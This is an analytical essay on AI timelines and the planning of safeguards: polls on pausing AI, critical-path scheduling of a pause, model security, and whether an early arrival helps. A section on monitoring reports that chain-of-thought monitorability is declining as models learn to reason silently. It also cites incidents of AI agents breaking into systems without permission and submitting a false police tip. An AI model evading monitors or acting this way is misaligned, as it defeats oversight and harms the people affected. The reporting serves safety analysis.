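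- In October 2025, just under two-thirds of adults supported an immediate pause until developers had proved that advanced AI was safe, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for strict AI rules.
- More than two-thirds of likely voters backed a proposal by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, in a poll by Data for Progress that the progressive news site Common Dreams reported.
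- In September 2026, Quinnipiac gave people four options. Only 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until somebody could evaluate its safety, while 47% wanted them to slow down.

Many people who accept a pause when a poll offers only that option seem to prefer a slowdown when they can choose one. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* likewise found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Support for safety rules is stronger. Quinnipiac found that 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, while 9% were opposed. In June, voters polled for the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) chose mandatory safety and security standards over every alternative, though the institute is an advocacy group and decided which alternatives to offer.

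Opinion on AI has sometimes changed quickly. According to Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026), the share of Americans expecting AI to do more harm than good rose by 11 points in the year to March 2026, nearly as fast as support for nuclear power fell around the time of the Three Mile Island accident. The share then stopped rising and was 53% in September.

The change has also been uneven across political groups. In YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share among conservatives went from 45% to 44%. If worry about AI becomes partisan, laws that need votes from both parties will be harder to pass.

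All these polls came before METR's assessment of Anthropic and the November forecasts, so nobody can yet tell how the public reacted to either.

### What people expect by 2030

People can want AI to slow down without thinking it is urgent. In August 2026, Anthropic asked 10,980 American adults and 1,334 of its own staff mostly the same questions. A Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), reports that the two groups had similar views of what AI could already do, but they disagreed about the next few years. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 91% of the staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. More than half of the staff thought AI could do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of American workers.

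Anthropic's staff aren't neutral judges, since people who expect AI to matter a lot are more likely to work there, and many profit from its success. But when Todd checked old predictions, he found that the public had underestimated AI progress more than the experts had.

The groups seem to agree about the effects of fast progress. In both, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. The researchers think the groups differ in their experience of AI rather than their theories of the economy. Among people who use AI at work, 59% of the staff said it could cut a task to a quarter of the usual time or less, compared with 26% of the public.

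Voters' expectations about AI affect how urgent the issue seems to them. A voter who thinks AI might do a quarter of their job by 2030 has reason to want sensible rules eventually, but not to demand a law by next summer.

### AI in the November 2026 elections

Before the midterm elections, neither party had much to gain from AI as an issue. Labow reports that 23% of adults trusted the Democrats more to handle it and 21% trusted the Republicans more, while 39% trusted neither. Voters who wanted slower AI development often had no obvious way to vote for it.

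After the elections, the newsletter Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) concluded that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Campaign groups funded by the AI industry did poorly, and those that favored safety rules did well. This is weak evidence that voters rewarded candidates for their position on AI, because Democrats won by wide margins nearly everywhere and some of those candidates would have won anyway.

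The local measures are better evidence, because voters decided them separately from the choice of party. CNBC counted 41 measures in 10 states on restricting data centers, and voters sided against the data centers in nearly all of them. Such votes could slow construction in some places, but the campaigns were mostly about electricity bills, water and air pollution, so the results don't show that people would vote to limit what AI companies train.

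### Is public opinion the bottleneck?

The case for treating public opinion as the main obstacle has five premises:

1. The strongest safeguards, such as a binding pause or a treaty, need political decisions.
2. Politicians won't make these decisions until most voters want them to.
3. Most voters don't want them to yet.
4. Changing that many minds takes a decade or more.
5. A SAR could arrive in 2027.

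If all five were true, a finished treaty text or monitoring device could not be used until the public had been persuaded.

The first premise is mostly true, although companies could also agree to pause by themselves. The second is too strong. In 1967, the US Supreme Court struck down state bans on interracial marriage when only about a fifth of Americans approved of such marriages. Politicians can also act ahead of the public, especially when few people are paying attention, but this is much harder when the policy has large, visible costs.

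The third premise is false for safety standards and for a slowdown, because large majorities already want both. It may be true for a complete stop. The fourth premise fits smoking and same-sex marriage but not nuclear power, and it matters much less if a majority already exists.

So the reply is mostly right that the real delay lies in salience and legislation. Federal law still doesn't require the independent safety standards that 86% of Americans want, and Congress hasn't passed the Sanders-Casar bill. Low trust in government probably contributes. Fox News reported a poll in which 63% of registered voters doubted that the federal government could regulate AI properly, a figure that has changed little since 2023. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) found that eight in ten voters favored a careful approach but disagreed about who should be in charge of it, so a legislator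 who proposes a particular regulator can't count on support from all of them.

This reply only partly solves the problem, because legislation can take years too. The freeze movement needed about three years to win a nonbinding vote in one chamber. But Congress can move quickly when it has a draft ready and a scandal forces it to act. In June 2002, the telecommunications company WorldCom admitted to a huge accounting fraud, and President Bush signed a major law on corporate accounting five weeks later. Legislators had been working on the bill since the energy company Enron collapsed the previous year.

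President Trump may be the most important person to persuade if an AI law is to pass in early 2027. The Democrats take control of Congress in January, but Trump can veto their bills, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. Because of competition with China, he has resisted calls to slow AI development. In the AP-NORC poll, 67% of adults disapproved of his handling of AI. That disapproval might change his mind, but he can't run for another term, so he has less reason than most politicians to fear it.

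Advocates also need to know what they would ask for if people suddenly started to care. A 2024 post, *robo's Shortform*, criticized people worried about AI for having no plan for when 40% of the public realized that AI really could take over. The 38% who told Quinnipiac they were very concerned come close to that number, though many of them are probably less worried than the people robo had in mind. Campaigners can recruit supporters and draft bills now, which would be useful whether public attention came in 2027 or 2032.

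### Whether a pause should wait until people understand

Some people who take the danger seriously think a pause in 2027 could come too early. Kokotajlo and Erdil discussed this in their November episode with Patel, and Erdil thinks it is too early to pause. Patel took the subtitle from one objection to an early pause: "If we pause now, people still won't understand what's at stake."

Voters who don't expect AI to change much by 2030 might support a pause at first, then turn against it if share prices fell or new medicines were delayed. If no disaster followed, they might conclude that the pause had been unnecessary, which would make a second one harder to get. Waiting to pause would do less harm if Erdil is right that full automation is probably many years away.

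Kokotajlo thinks there isn't time to wait. He told Patel that people would probably lose control of AI within a couple of years unless companies slowed down substantially. His colleague Eli Lifland, in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), calls for a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious about a deal. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, Lifland would resume development as slowly as the United States could without losing.

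Katja Grace, a cofounder of AI Impacts, argues in *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026) that stopping dangerous AI soon matters far more than avoiding too much regulation. Grace thinks there is little risk that a pause in development would become permanent, and disagrees with colleagues who consider the public too unpredictable to involve.

A pause would give people more time to catch up if they learn what is at stake from hearings, journalism and public argument, but it would remove their main source of learning if they learn mainly by using more capable AI. Anthropic's surveys give some support to the view that people learn through use, since the people with the most experience of AI expect the fastest progress.

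But continuing development wouldn't necessarily teach the public much either, because voters wouldn't see a SAR that a company was using only for its own research. By the time the public understood, it might be too late for a pause to help.

People can support a pause for different reasons. Some worry about extinction, while others worry more about work. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver, told the Associated Press that his main concern was people losing their jobs, including him. Together these groups could be large enough to start a pause. Keeping them together would be harder, because a pause on training new models wouldn't stop companies from replacing workers with the models they already had.

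## How delays in one safeguard hold up the others

Even a lasting majority in favor of a pause couldn't start one by itself. Someone also has to negotiate the pause, verify that countries comply and protect the paused models from theft. A shared deadline makes safeguards late by leaving each of them too little time. A plan can also be late because some work can't start until other work ends, even if each safeguard would have been quick enough alone.

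### The critical path method

Engineers have a standard way to find which delays matter. *Critical-Path Planning and Scheduling* (Kelley and Walker, 1959) describes a method that the chemical company DuPont and the computer maker Remington Rand developed for large engineering projects. Planners break a project into jobs and ask what has to come just before each one, what comes just after and what can happen at the same time. They estimate how long each job takes. Working forward from the start gives the earliest time each job could begin, and working backward from the end gives the latest time it could finish without delaying the project.

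A job's float is how late it can run without delaying the whole:

float = latest finish − earliest start − duration

A job with no float is critical, so each month it slips delays the project by a month. The critical jobs form at least one unbroken chain from start to finish, called a critical path. Float is measured against the rest of the plan, whereas the slack in a safeguard's schedule, *R* − *L*, is measured against the arrival of AI.

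The first full test was on a $10 million chemical plant. Only about 10% of the jobs were critical, as were seven of the 156 deliveries. DuPont's ordinary schedulers had missed three of those critical deliveries. The method produced a schedule two months shorter at no extra cost, and another that saved two more months for a 1% rise in direct costs. DuPont didn't use the test schedules to run the project, so these savings were only projected. Kelley and Walker thought a manager without this information would have rushed every job and spent many times more.

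### A plan that takes 66 months

The durations in this illustrative example are guesses. In December 2026 a government adopts a plan to pause frontier AI development and solve alignment during the pause. Winning a public mandate takes 12 months. Diplomats then bargain for 18 months while engineers spend 24 months on verification. The treaty takes six more months to enter into force. The pause then begins, and researchers need 24 months of it for alignment work. Security work takes 30 months from the start of the plan and must be finished before the pause begins.

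| Task | Earliest start | Duration | Latest finish | Float | Progress by month 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public mandate | Month 0 | 12 months | Month 12 | 0 | Complete |
| Bargaining | Month 12 | 18 months | Month 36 | 6 months | Two thirds |
| Verification | Month 12 | 24 months | Month 36 | 0 | Half |
| Entry into force | Month 36 | 6 months | Month 42 | 0 | Not begun |
| Security | Month 0 | 30 months | Month 42 | 12 months | Four fifths |
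| Alignment work | Month 42 | 24 months | Month 66 | 0 | Not begun |

The critical path consists of the mandate (12 months), verification (24), entry into force (6) and the alignment work (24). It takes 66 months in total, so the plan ends in June 2032.

Halving the time spent on bargaining would not make the pause start any sooner, because the diplomats would finish in month 21 and wait 15 months for the engineers to finish verification. Halving the time spent on verification brings the start forward by only six months, because the pause then has to wait for bargaining. Security can run a year late without delaying the pause, but if it runs 18 months late, the pause starts six months late even if everything else is on time.

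Suppose AI arrives after 24 months, in December 2028. The government has its mandate, but the treaty is two thirds finished, the verification system half finished and the security program four fifths finished, and none of the safeguards is in force. The plan only had to reach the start of the pause before AI arrived, but the pause isn't due to start until month 42, 18 months too late.

Uncertainty delays such plans further. Suppose two jobs start together, both must end before a third can begin, and each is equally likely to take 18 months or 30. Each takes 24 months on average. But if their delays are independent, the chance that both take 18 months is only one in four, so the third job starts after 27 months on average. A planner who relied on the average durations would expect it to start three months too early, even if every estimate was right.

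### Christiano's case for securing models first

In the example, security has a year of slack. But Paul Christiano thinks security is already delaying other safeguards, because a company that can't protect its models and methods can't safely slow down.

Christiano expects that if AI research speeds up suddenly, companies will at some point lose the ability to control the systems they are producing, and will probably need to slow down. He told Patel that slowing down would be "very costly and painful," partly because the companies' security is so weak. If a company built a very powerful system and held it back for safety reasons, there would be a good chance that someone would steal the system, or the techniques for building it, and race ahead.

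There is good evidence that security is weak. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports Christiano's claim that "extremely unsophisticated actors" recently got into systems at both OpenAI and Anthropic. They reached the workplace messaging service Slack or OpenAI's shared code, which gave them enough access to take most of the companies' algorithmic work. One known break-in was a demonstration in July, in which the security startup Hacktron took control of two OpenAI employees' accounts, according to *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China* (Harjas, 2026). A major state's hackers could presumably do at least as well.

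Christiano therefore wants companies to stop improving their pretraining and reinforcement learning algorithms now, and to resume when they can protect the results. He notes that such improvements spread to other developers fairly easily even without theft. He thinks fixing security would take at least months, and possibly six to 12 months.

A company that can't safely slow down later may still be able to pause safely now, because there is less to steal. Someone who robbed a paused company today would get the methods behind today's models, whereas a theft during an intelligence explosion might yield an automated researcher or even a superintelligence.

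Companies could also improve security without pausing development, since the two mostly need different people. But if Christiano's forecast of superintelligence is right, a 12-month security program running alongside normal development would have about a one in three chance of finishing too late.

The estimate of six to 12 months is probably the weakest part of the proposal. Christiano is worried about theft by China, and Nevo's government sprint to stop such attackers would take two to three years. Six to 12 months of work might keep out startups and criminal gangs but not a determined state. The pause would then have to last much longer than Christiano suggests, or it would end before companies had solved the problem that justified it.

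### Whether rivals would catch up

Christiano admits that few people share his view. Before his interview, several writers had argued against AI companies stopping by themselves, and their objections also apply to his proposal.

Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, argues that AI companies can afford expensive precautions only if they have a lead. If the leading companies paused now, the trailing ones would catch up, and everyone would take more risks. (Decker also thinks there is no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within three years, so he sees less need to hurry. The AI startup Mechanize sponsored his post, though he says his views are independent.)

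Transformer's *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang* puts the American lead over Chinese models at about seven months. A six-month pause could use up most of that lead, and a 12-month pause all of it. Google might catch up even sooner if only OpenAI and Anthropic paused.

These are upper limits on the loss, since rivals might slow down too. Chinese companies describe computing power as their main bottleneck, and a pause in America wouldn't give them more chips. They would also have fewer new American methods to copy. And if China can steal the leading models, the effective lead is much shorter than seven months. Harjas makes this point about a superhuman automated researcher, whose theft would leave American companies with no lead to use for safety work.

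A company could also limit what it loses by pausing if it makes the pause conditional. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, describes a company that stops capabilities research, moves the staff to alignment and products, and resumes if others don't follow. The company could define the pause to suit its own teams, which is much easier than negotiating a definition with competitors. Irving warns that deciding whether rivals are responding is harder than it sounds, because the evidence would be ambiguous and companies don't usually act on ambiguous evidence.

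OpenAI has already done something similar on a small scale. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* explains that the company temporarily slowed the scaling of its models so that monitoring, alignment and security could meet its standards. The slowdown included a two-week pause in reinforcement learning. It followed the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that OpenAI's Astra model might have reached the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking ability. So a company can make development wait for its safeguards without a treaty or a new law. But Christiano's pause would last at least six months rather than two weeks, which would give rivals much more time to react.

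For a longer pause, companies need a way to see what their rivals are doing. Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic cofounder Jack Clark, summarizes a game theory paper about firms racing toward a disaster. When the firms have little trust in each other, every equilibrium (a set of choices that no firm would gain by changing alone) ends in the disaster. With moderate trust, stopping at once and racing until the disaster are both equilibria. With high trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. If the firms can detect cheating fast enough, they will keep to a stop without outside enforcement.

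The result suggests that a lasting pause depends on verification, though real companies have more than two choices and nobody knows how much OpenAI and Anthropic trust each other. The newsletter also printed a joint statement that gives the same two reasons why slowing down is hard: competition discourages any company or country from doing it alone, and the world lacks the tools to coordinate the pace of development across the whole frontier.

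### Whether a pause now would come too early

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, would prefer a global pause lasting decades, but he also wants a fallback in case governments can't agree on one. *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026) argues against the strategy "stop unilaterally and raise awareness" (SURA). Alexander instead wants the leading safety-minded companies to pause together for as long as their joint lead allows, at the last possible moment, when AI on the brink of superintelligence can help them with alignment. A company that used up a seven-month lead today would be doing its alignment research with much weaker AI.

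This objection is strong against using a pause now for alignment research, but weaker against Christiano's proposal. He wants time for security, and companies can start restricting access and rebuilding their networks without waiting for better AI. Alexander's fallback also depends on security, because a company would lose its lead if a rival stole its model just before the late pause. It may be best to secure the models first and pause for alignment later, but a company might not have enough of a lead to do both.

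*Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026) argues that a pause would probably bring an AI winter and that restarting would be hard, because AI progress in the short run is driven by investment, which depends heavily on investor sentiment. Katja Grace had argued three weeks earlier that people are unlikely to forget about a technology if it really is so valuable. A pause limited to algorithms should also frighten investors less than a full stop, because companies could keep selling their existing models. It might still lower share prices, and a company that needed to raise money that year would have a strong reason to end the pause early.

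### Dependencies that planners can remove

Some steps in the 66-month plan follow others only because the planner scheduled them that way. Engineers can develop monitoring devices before the public demands a treaty. IFP recommends that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures now, and that countries with national AI institutes build the technical capacity for verification together. Diplomats can start early too, and researchers can do much of their alignment work on today's models.

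The table adds these changes one at a time.

| Change to the plan | Pause begins | Alignment work ends |
|---|---|---|
| None | Month 42 | Month 66 (June 2032) |
| Engineers start on verification at once | Month 36 | Month 60 (December 2031) |
| Diplomats also do six months of their work before the mandate | Month 30 | Month 54 (June 2031) |
| Researchers also do half the alignment work before the pause | Month 30 | Month 42 (June 2030) |

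The second change leaves the security program with no float. Even if the treaty could then enter into force in two months, as the 1963 test ban did, the pause would still wait until month 30 for the security program. This is why IFP also wants defense and intelligence agencies to agree on guidelines for protecting model weights and build a prototype in a government facility, whatever happens in the negotiations.

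Other dependencies are real. A treaty can't enter into force before governments agree on a text, and engineers can't install monitoring devices in a rival's data centers without permission. Some alignment experiments need models that don't exist yet. Christiano argues that a late slowdown depends on security. It also depends on somebody noticing that it is time to slow down, and Christiano thinks companies' risk assessment and governance probably aren't good enough for that.

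Planners can sometimes get around a real dependency with a temporary substitute. If AI is due in month 24, even the faster plan starts its pause six months too late. A pause by the companies could cover the gap, but only if it delayed AI's arrival by at least six months and every developer close to the frontier joined.

Preparing also helps when nobody knows which plan will be possible. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* that raising awareness, developing verification and persuading companies to take alignment seriously help with both a global pause and Alexander's fallback, though not equally.

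But working in parallel requires more people at the same time. Kelley and Walker's basic method doesn't account for how many workers are available, so a schedule can be logically possible but impractical. On one project, the schedule called for 27 mechanics when only eight were available, and fixing this made the critical path about 20% longer. If a shortage of experts lengthened the 30 months before the pause by the same proportion, the pause would start in month 36, and the government would lose six of the 12 months it had gained by starting early.

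## Whether shorter timelines make some safeguards easier

If AI arrived in 2027, the shortage of experts would be worse than in the 66-month plan, because nobody could train more of them in time. But an early arrival might have advantages. There would be fewer AI chips and fewer companies building advanced AI. Models might still reason in readable text, plans could address specific people and systems, and each person's work might have more effect.

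### Less computing power and a slower takeoff

In February 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that many people at the company considered "short timelines and slow takeoff speeds" the safest combination. One reason was the computing overhang, the computing power already available when somebody discovers how to use it for much more capable AI.

Suppose each copy of an AI researcher needs ten chips. A company with a million chips could run 100,000 copies as soon as it had trained the first. If it trained the first copy years later, when it had ten million chips, it could run a million copies, and its research might speed up much more suddenly.

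A late arrival with a slow takeoff would be safer still, so the argument works only if waiting makes a fast takeoff more likely. Time during a takeoff must also be more useful than time before it. That is plausible, because alignment researchers could experiment on very powerful systems, and governments tend to regulate things they have already seen.

The overhang is also an argument against some pauses. Suppose chips and algorithms contribute equally to AI progress, and a six-month pause stops work on algorithms while companies keep installing chips. When the pause ends, the extra chips let developers jump ahead by about three months of progress. The pause therefore gains six months now and loses about three later, which is a bad trade if a month during takeoff is worth more than two months today. A pause that also stopped companies from adding chips would avoid this problem.

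OpenAI's later behavior fits poorly with its argument. In January 2025, OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on data centers over four years. The strategy also relies on companies being careful once the takeoff begins. Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* compared OpenAI's statement to an oil company's promise to do everything environmentalists wanted once climate change became a real threat.

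A more serious objection is that a fast takeoff may be more likely if AI arrives early. Forethought says AI could speed up its own development by improving software, designing better chips and expanding chip production. Software can improve fastest, and AI will probably automate that work first. So if AI arrives in 2027, most of the takeoff could come from better software running on chips that companies already have.

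The evidence from 2026 mostly supports Forethought. METR found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled without faster growth in training compute. If Erdil is right that AI can't keep improving itself for long without more chips, a small stock of chips would slow the takeoff, which would make OpenAI's argument much stronger. But planners shouldn't count on a slow takeoff in 2027.

### Few companies and one chip supply chain

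An agreement is easier to reach when fewer companies have to join it. Six companies have so far promised the White House that they will hire auditors. If each company has to trust every other, there are 15 pairs among six companies, compared with 1,225 among 50.

The supply of advanced chips is even more concentrated. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines needed to print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan's TSMC makes most of the chips. A few governments could therefore restrict who gets them. By 2035, China might have a complete supply chain of its own. Forethought's analysis includes one co-author's estimates of the chance that the United States, rather than China, would win the race: 95% if AI research became fully automated by the end of 2027, 80% if by 2035, and 50% if by 2045.

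The problem is that other developers follow the leaders closely, and many of them publish open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far each of these models was behind the first publicly available closed model to score as high on an index of AI performance. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177.

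These gaps show no clear trend. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it came out in 2024, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out in November 2026. The gap in hacking ability is larger, at six to seven months according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a gap of four to seven months for two slightly older Chinese models, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025.

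If an American company released a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) in September 2027 and open-weight models continued to trail by three to seven months, anyone could download a similar model between December 2027 and April 2028. The real gap could be longer, because companies may have strong unreleased models and might keep a SAR to themselves. But once a developer publishes a model's weights, no regulator can recall them.

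Commercial pressure makes this harder to prevent. Williams (2026) warns in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* that America's closed frontier models could be losing ground to cheaper, open alternatives. An agreement among the leading American companies could therefore control the first SAR, but perhaps for only a few months.

The chip supply chain is also less useful in 2027 than it looks. Governments can block new sales, but much of the hardware for a 2027 SAR is already in data centers, and chip makers need years to add monitoring features to new chips. The supply chain may be most useful if AI arrives around 2030, when chip makers would have had time to build those features but China might still depend on foreign suppliers.

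### Models that reason in readable text

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Another AI system can read this text and sometimes catch a model planning something it shouldn't. A SAR that arrived in 2027 would probably be a descendant of these models, while one that arrived in 2035 might work very differently.

Forethought similarly argues that it is relatively easy to train good behavior into today's models because developers first train them on human writing, which gives them a deep understanding of human values. Training good behavior would be much harder with an AI that had learned only by playing strategy games such as StarCraft.

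The best objection is that readable reasoning is already becoming less reliable. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can use the available evidence to work out an AI system's behavior and notice when something has gone wrong. According to *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, the institute interviewed 25 experts for a May 2026 report on how monitorability could decline. It then tracked the relevant properties in pre-release tests of frontier models. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., December 2, 2026) reported that many of these properties were weakening, some faster than the institute had anticipated.

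OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) helps explain why. The researchers measured how well models could reason without writing anything down and how much control they had over what they wrote. Models that are better at predicting text can reason more without writing, and some changes to a model's design also increase this ability. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase a model's control over its chain of thought. The researchers call these measures imperfect, but conclude that chains of thought will become harder to monitor as developers make models more intelligent.

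This weakens the argument because it suggests that monitorability depends more on a model's capabilities than on the year. If the abilities that make a model a SAR also make its reasoning less informative, people will have this problem whether the SAR arrives in 2027 or 2035, but the later date would give researchers eight more years to find other ways to monitor it. An earlier arrival helps only to the extent that developers would have spent those years adopting designs whose reasoning is even harder to read.

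Monitors can also check a model's actions, which would still be useful if its written reasoning became worthless. People already need such checks. *Suspicious Minds* (Winter and O'Keefe, 2026) describes several incidents this year in which AI agents acted without permission. OpenAI's agents got into computer systems belonging to Hugging Face and to OpenAI itself, and an Anthropic agent submitted a false tip to a real police department. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports another incident during the institute's own testing.

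### Known companies, people and systems

If AI arrives soon, planners already know roughly who will build it and what it will look like. They can write procedures for particular companies, test them on current models and talk to the people who will have to follow them. Forethought thinks detailed plans that use techniques ready now are most valuable under short timelines. It also points out that many AI safety researchers work for the leading companies or collaborate with them. These researchers would probably have less influence over a project run by a government, especially China's.

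People were already making such comparisons in 2022. One set out what to expect, and what to do, if AGI arrived in 5 to 10 years or in 15 to 20:

| | AGI in 5 to 10 years | AGI in 15 to 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Who builds it | Probably one of fewer than 15 companies already trying | Perhaps a new company or a government |
| Whom to persuade | AI companies | National governments |
| Whom to recruit | Senior researchers and highly motivated young people | A much wider community, including people in China |

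Some of the comparison's estimates have held up well. It gave an 85% chance that any AGI built before 2030 would come from an organization already trying to build it, which still looks likely. It also gave a 70% chance that national policy wouldn't have strong positive effects in time, and the United States still has no federal law requiring safety standards for frontier AI.

Other parts look worse. It ranked OpenAI and DeepMind as the most likely developers and didn't mention Anthropic, where METR later found fast progress. It also leaned against telling the general public about the danger, because that might persuade governments to join the race. By 2026, governments and the public were already paying attention, so keeping quiet would achieve little.

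People who know whom to persuade can still fail. OpenAI's Superalignment team worked inside one of the leading companies and didn't get the computing power it needed. A concrete plan could also depend too heavily on a few executives, who might change their minds or lose their jobs. Still, knowing whom to persuade is an advantage, and probably the easiest one to use quickly.

### Fewer people working on the problem

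When few people work on a problem, the most useful tasks may still need doing, so an extra person can achieve more. Forethought estimates that the effective altruism community, which supports a lot of AI safety work, has historically grown by 10% to 25% a year. At that rate, it would be two to six times as large in 2035 as in 2027. If each doubling of the workforce does the same amount of good, an extra person would contribute two to six times as much in 2027 as in 2035.

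This shows that extra help would be more valuable, but not that the safeguards would be easier to build. Suppose ten researchers give the world a 20% chance of avoiding disaster, and an eleventh adds two percentage points. Suppose a hundred researchers give it a 60% chance, and one more adds 0.2 points. The eleventh researcher makes ten times as much difference as the hundred-and-first, but the world with a hundred researchers is still safer.

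The argument also assumes that a small group can finish something useful. Ten extra people might train evaluators in 2027, but they couldn't complete a secure data center that needed hundreds of workers and two more years. And someone who spends 2026 and 2027 recruiting and training others could achieve more by 2035 than someone who does research alone.

Alignment research is also getting more support. In February 2026, AISI announced that the Alignment Project was funding 60 research projects and that new partners had brought its total funding to £27 million. That is little compared with the cost of building frontier AI, so the field may still be neglected, but with each new grant, its neglect becomes a slightly weaker reason to prefer short timelines.

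### Forethought's comparison of three dates

People deciding which timeline to prepare for need to know how likely each one is and how much good their work would do if it came true. Forethought calls the second part leverage. For work that reduces the risk of AI taking over, the calculation is:

expected impact = probability of the timeline × reduction in takeover risk × value of the future without a takeover

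The last term matters because avoiding a takeover is worth less if something else is likely to ruin the future. Mia and Will of Forethought separately estimated this term for three scenarios, in which AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. They treated the value of the future as the chance of avoiding four other failures. Each cell in the table gives Mia's estimate first and Will's second.

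| Chance of success, if AI doesn't take over | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 people don't end up controlling nearly everything | 76%, 80.1% | 80%, 86.5% | 75%, 80.1% |
| No other catastrophe, such as a great war or an engineered pandemic | 97%, 98.5% | 96%, 97% | 95%, 95.5% |
| People with good enough values have power | 57%, 16% | 65%, 19.5% | 55%, 13.7% |
| They reflect well and can bargain with people who have other values | 50%, 34.5% | 55%, 41.6% | 40%, 40.1% |
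| All four multiplied | 0.21, 0.044 | 0.27, 0.068 | 0.16, 0.042 |

(For 2045, Forethought gives totals of 0.14 and 0.043, which differ a little from what the four chances multiply to. The 2035 figure is the highest either way.)

Mia's estimates for the first row show why 2035 does best. Under the 2027 timeline, she gives the United States an 85% chance of getting a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate every other country, and China a 10% chance. She puts the risk of a coup at 22% if the United States gets it, and the risk of extreme concentration of power at about 50% if China does. Together these give about a 24% risk of extreme concentration of power, or a 76% chance of avoiding it. Under the 2035 timeline, she lowers the American coup risk to 10% because the takeoff is probably slower and people are better prepared. Under the 2045 timeline, she raises China's chance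 of dominance to 50%, which cancels out the improvement.

By Mia's figures, working on the 2027 timeline is better only for someone who could reduce takeover risk by at least 29% more if AI arrived in 2027 than if it arrived in 2035, because 0.27 is 29% more than 0.21. By Will's figures, the threshold is 54%. A researcher who could cut the risk by one percentage point if AI arrived in 2035 would need to cut it by about 1.3 points by Mia's figures, or 1.5 by Will's, if it arrived in 2027.

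Forethought thinks that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately might well pass this test, because if timelines are short, there would be more risk left to reduce and fewer people working on it. Funders probably wouldn't, since they need time to find good projects. People trying to improve futures without AI takeover should tentatively focus on longer timelines. Their work is useful only if humanity survives, which Forethought thinks is more likely with more time.

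These numbers are very rough. Mia and Will say they could easily have ranked 2027 first if they had used a slightly different model or done the same exercise on another day. They agree on which date is best, but their estimates of the chance that people with good enough values have power differ by a factor of three or more.

The analysis also dates from January 2026, before the forecasts shortened, and it leaves readers to supply the probability of each timeline. Someone who now considers the 2027 timeline twice as likely as the 2035 one should favor 2027 if they could reduce takeover risk at least 65% as much in that timeline as in the 2035 one on Mia's figures, or 77% as much on Will's. Many more people would meet that threshold. The higher probability gives them a reason to prepare for 2027 but doesn't make their work any easier. Some should also keep preparing for later dates, though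 Forethought's *Broad Timelines* warns that a plan is likely to be significantly disrupted if transformative AI arrives before the plan produces results.

### Which safeguards gain and which lose

An early arrival would probably help agreements between companies most, because there are few leading developers, safety researchers already know many of the people involved, and companies can act without waiting for a new law. It would help alignment research a little, because experiments on today's models are more likely to apply to a SAR that resembles them. Regulators would have fewer companies to inspect, which helps when they have so few experts.

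Shorter timelines help much less with security. Protecting six companies costs less than protecting 50, but each company still needs the same buildings and chips, which take just as long to make. A treaty might need fewer countries to sign it, but engineers would still have to develop most of the verification methods. Shorter timelines also reduce public support, because voters would have less time to see what AI can do before deciding how much to give up for safety.

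The five-layer example shows roughly how large the gains would have to be to offset a shock. Raising the chance of a short deadline from 50% to 90% raised the chance of losing every layer from 30% to 53%. If the advantages of an early arrival doubled the chance that alignment research and domestic institutions would each meet a short deadline, from 10% to 20%, the chance of losing every layer would fall to 42%. Returning it to 30% would require raising both layers' chances to about 33%.

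Gains that large seem unlikely because models are becoming harder to monitor and regulators already lack staff. An agreement between companies could do more because it could delay the deadline. If it lowered the chance of a short deadline from 90% to 70%, the chance of losing every layer would fall from 42% to 33%. But the best Chinese open-weight model is only about three months behind, so the companies would soon need Chinese developers to slow down too.

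## Plans written for transformative AI around 2027

Since December 2024, a few people have published plans for transformative AI arriving around 2027, and most of them make only modest claims for their plans. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research thought his suggestions fell far short of what was needed. The AI Futures Project subtitled the launch post for its plan "The least bad plan we currently know of." The plans differ most in how much they rely on governments.

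### Jurkovic's three-year plan

Nikola Jurkovic, an AI safety researcher, published *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines* in December 2024, drawing on workshops with about 50 people and on several war games. His median date for AGI was the end of 2027. He defined AGI as AI able to do 95% of the remote work that existed in 2022.

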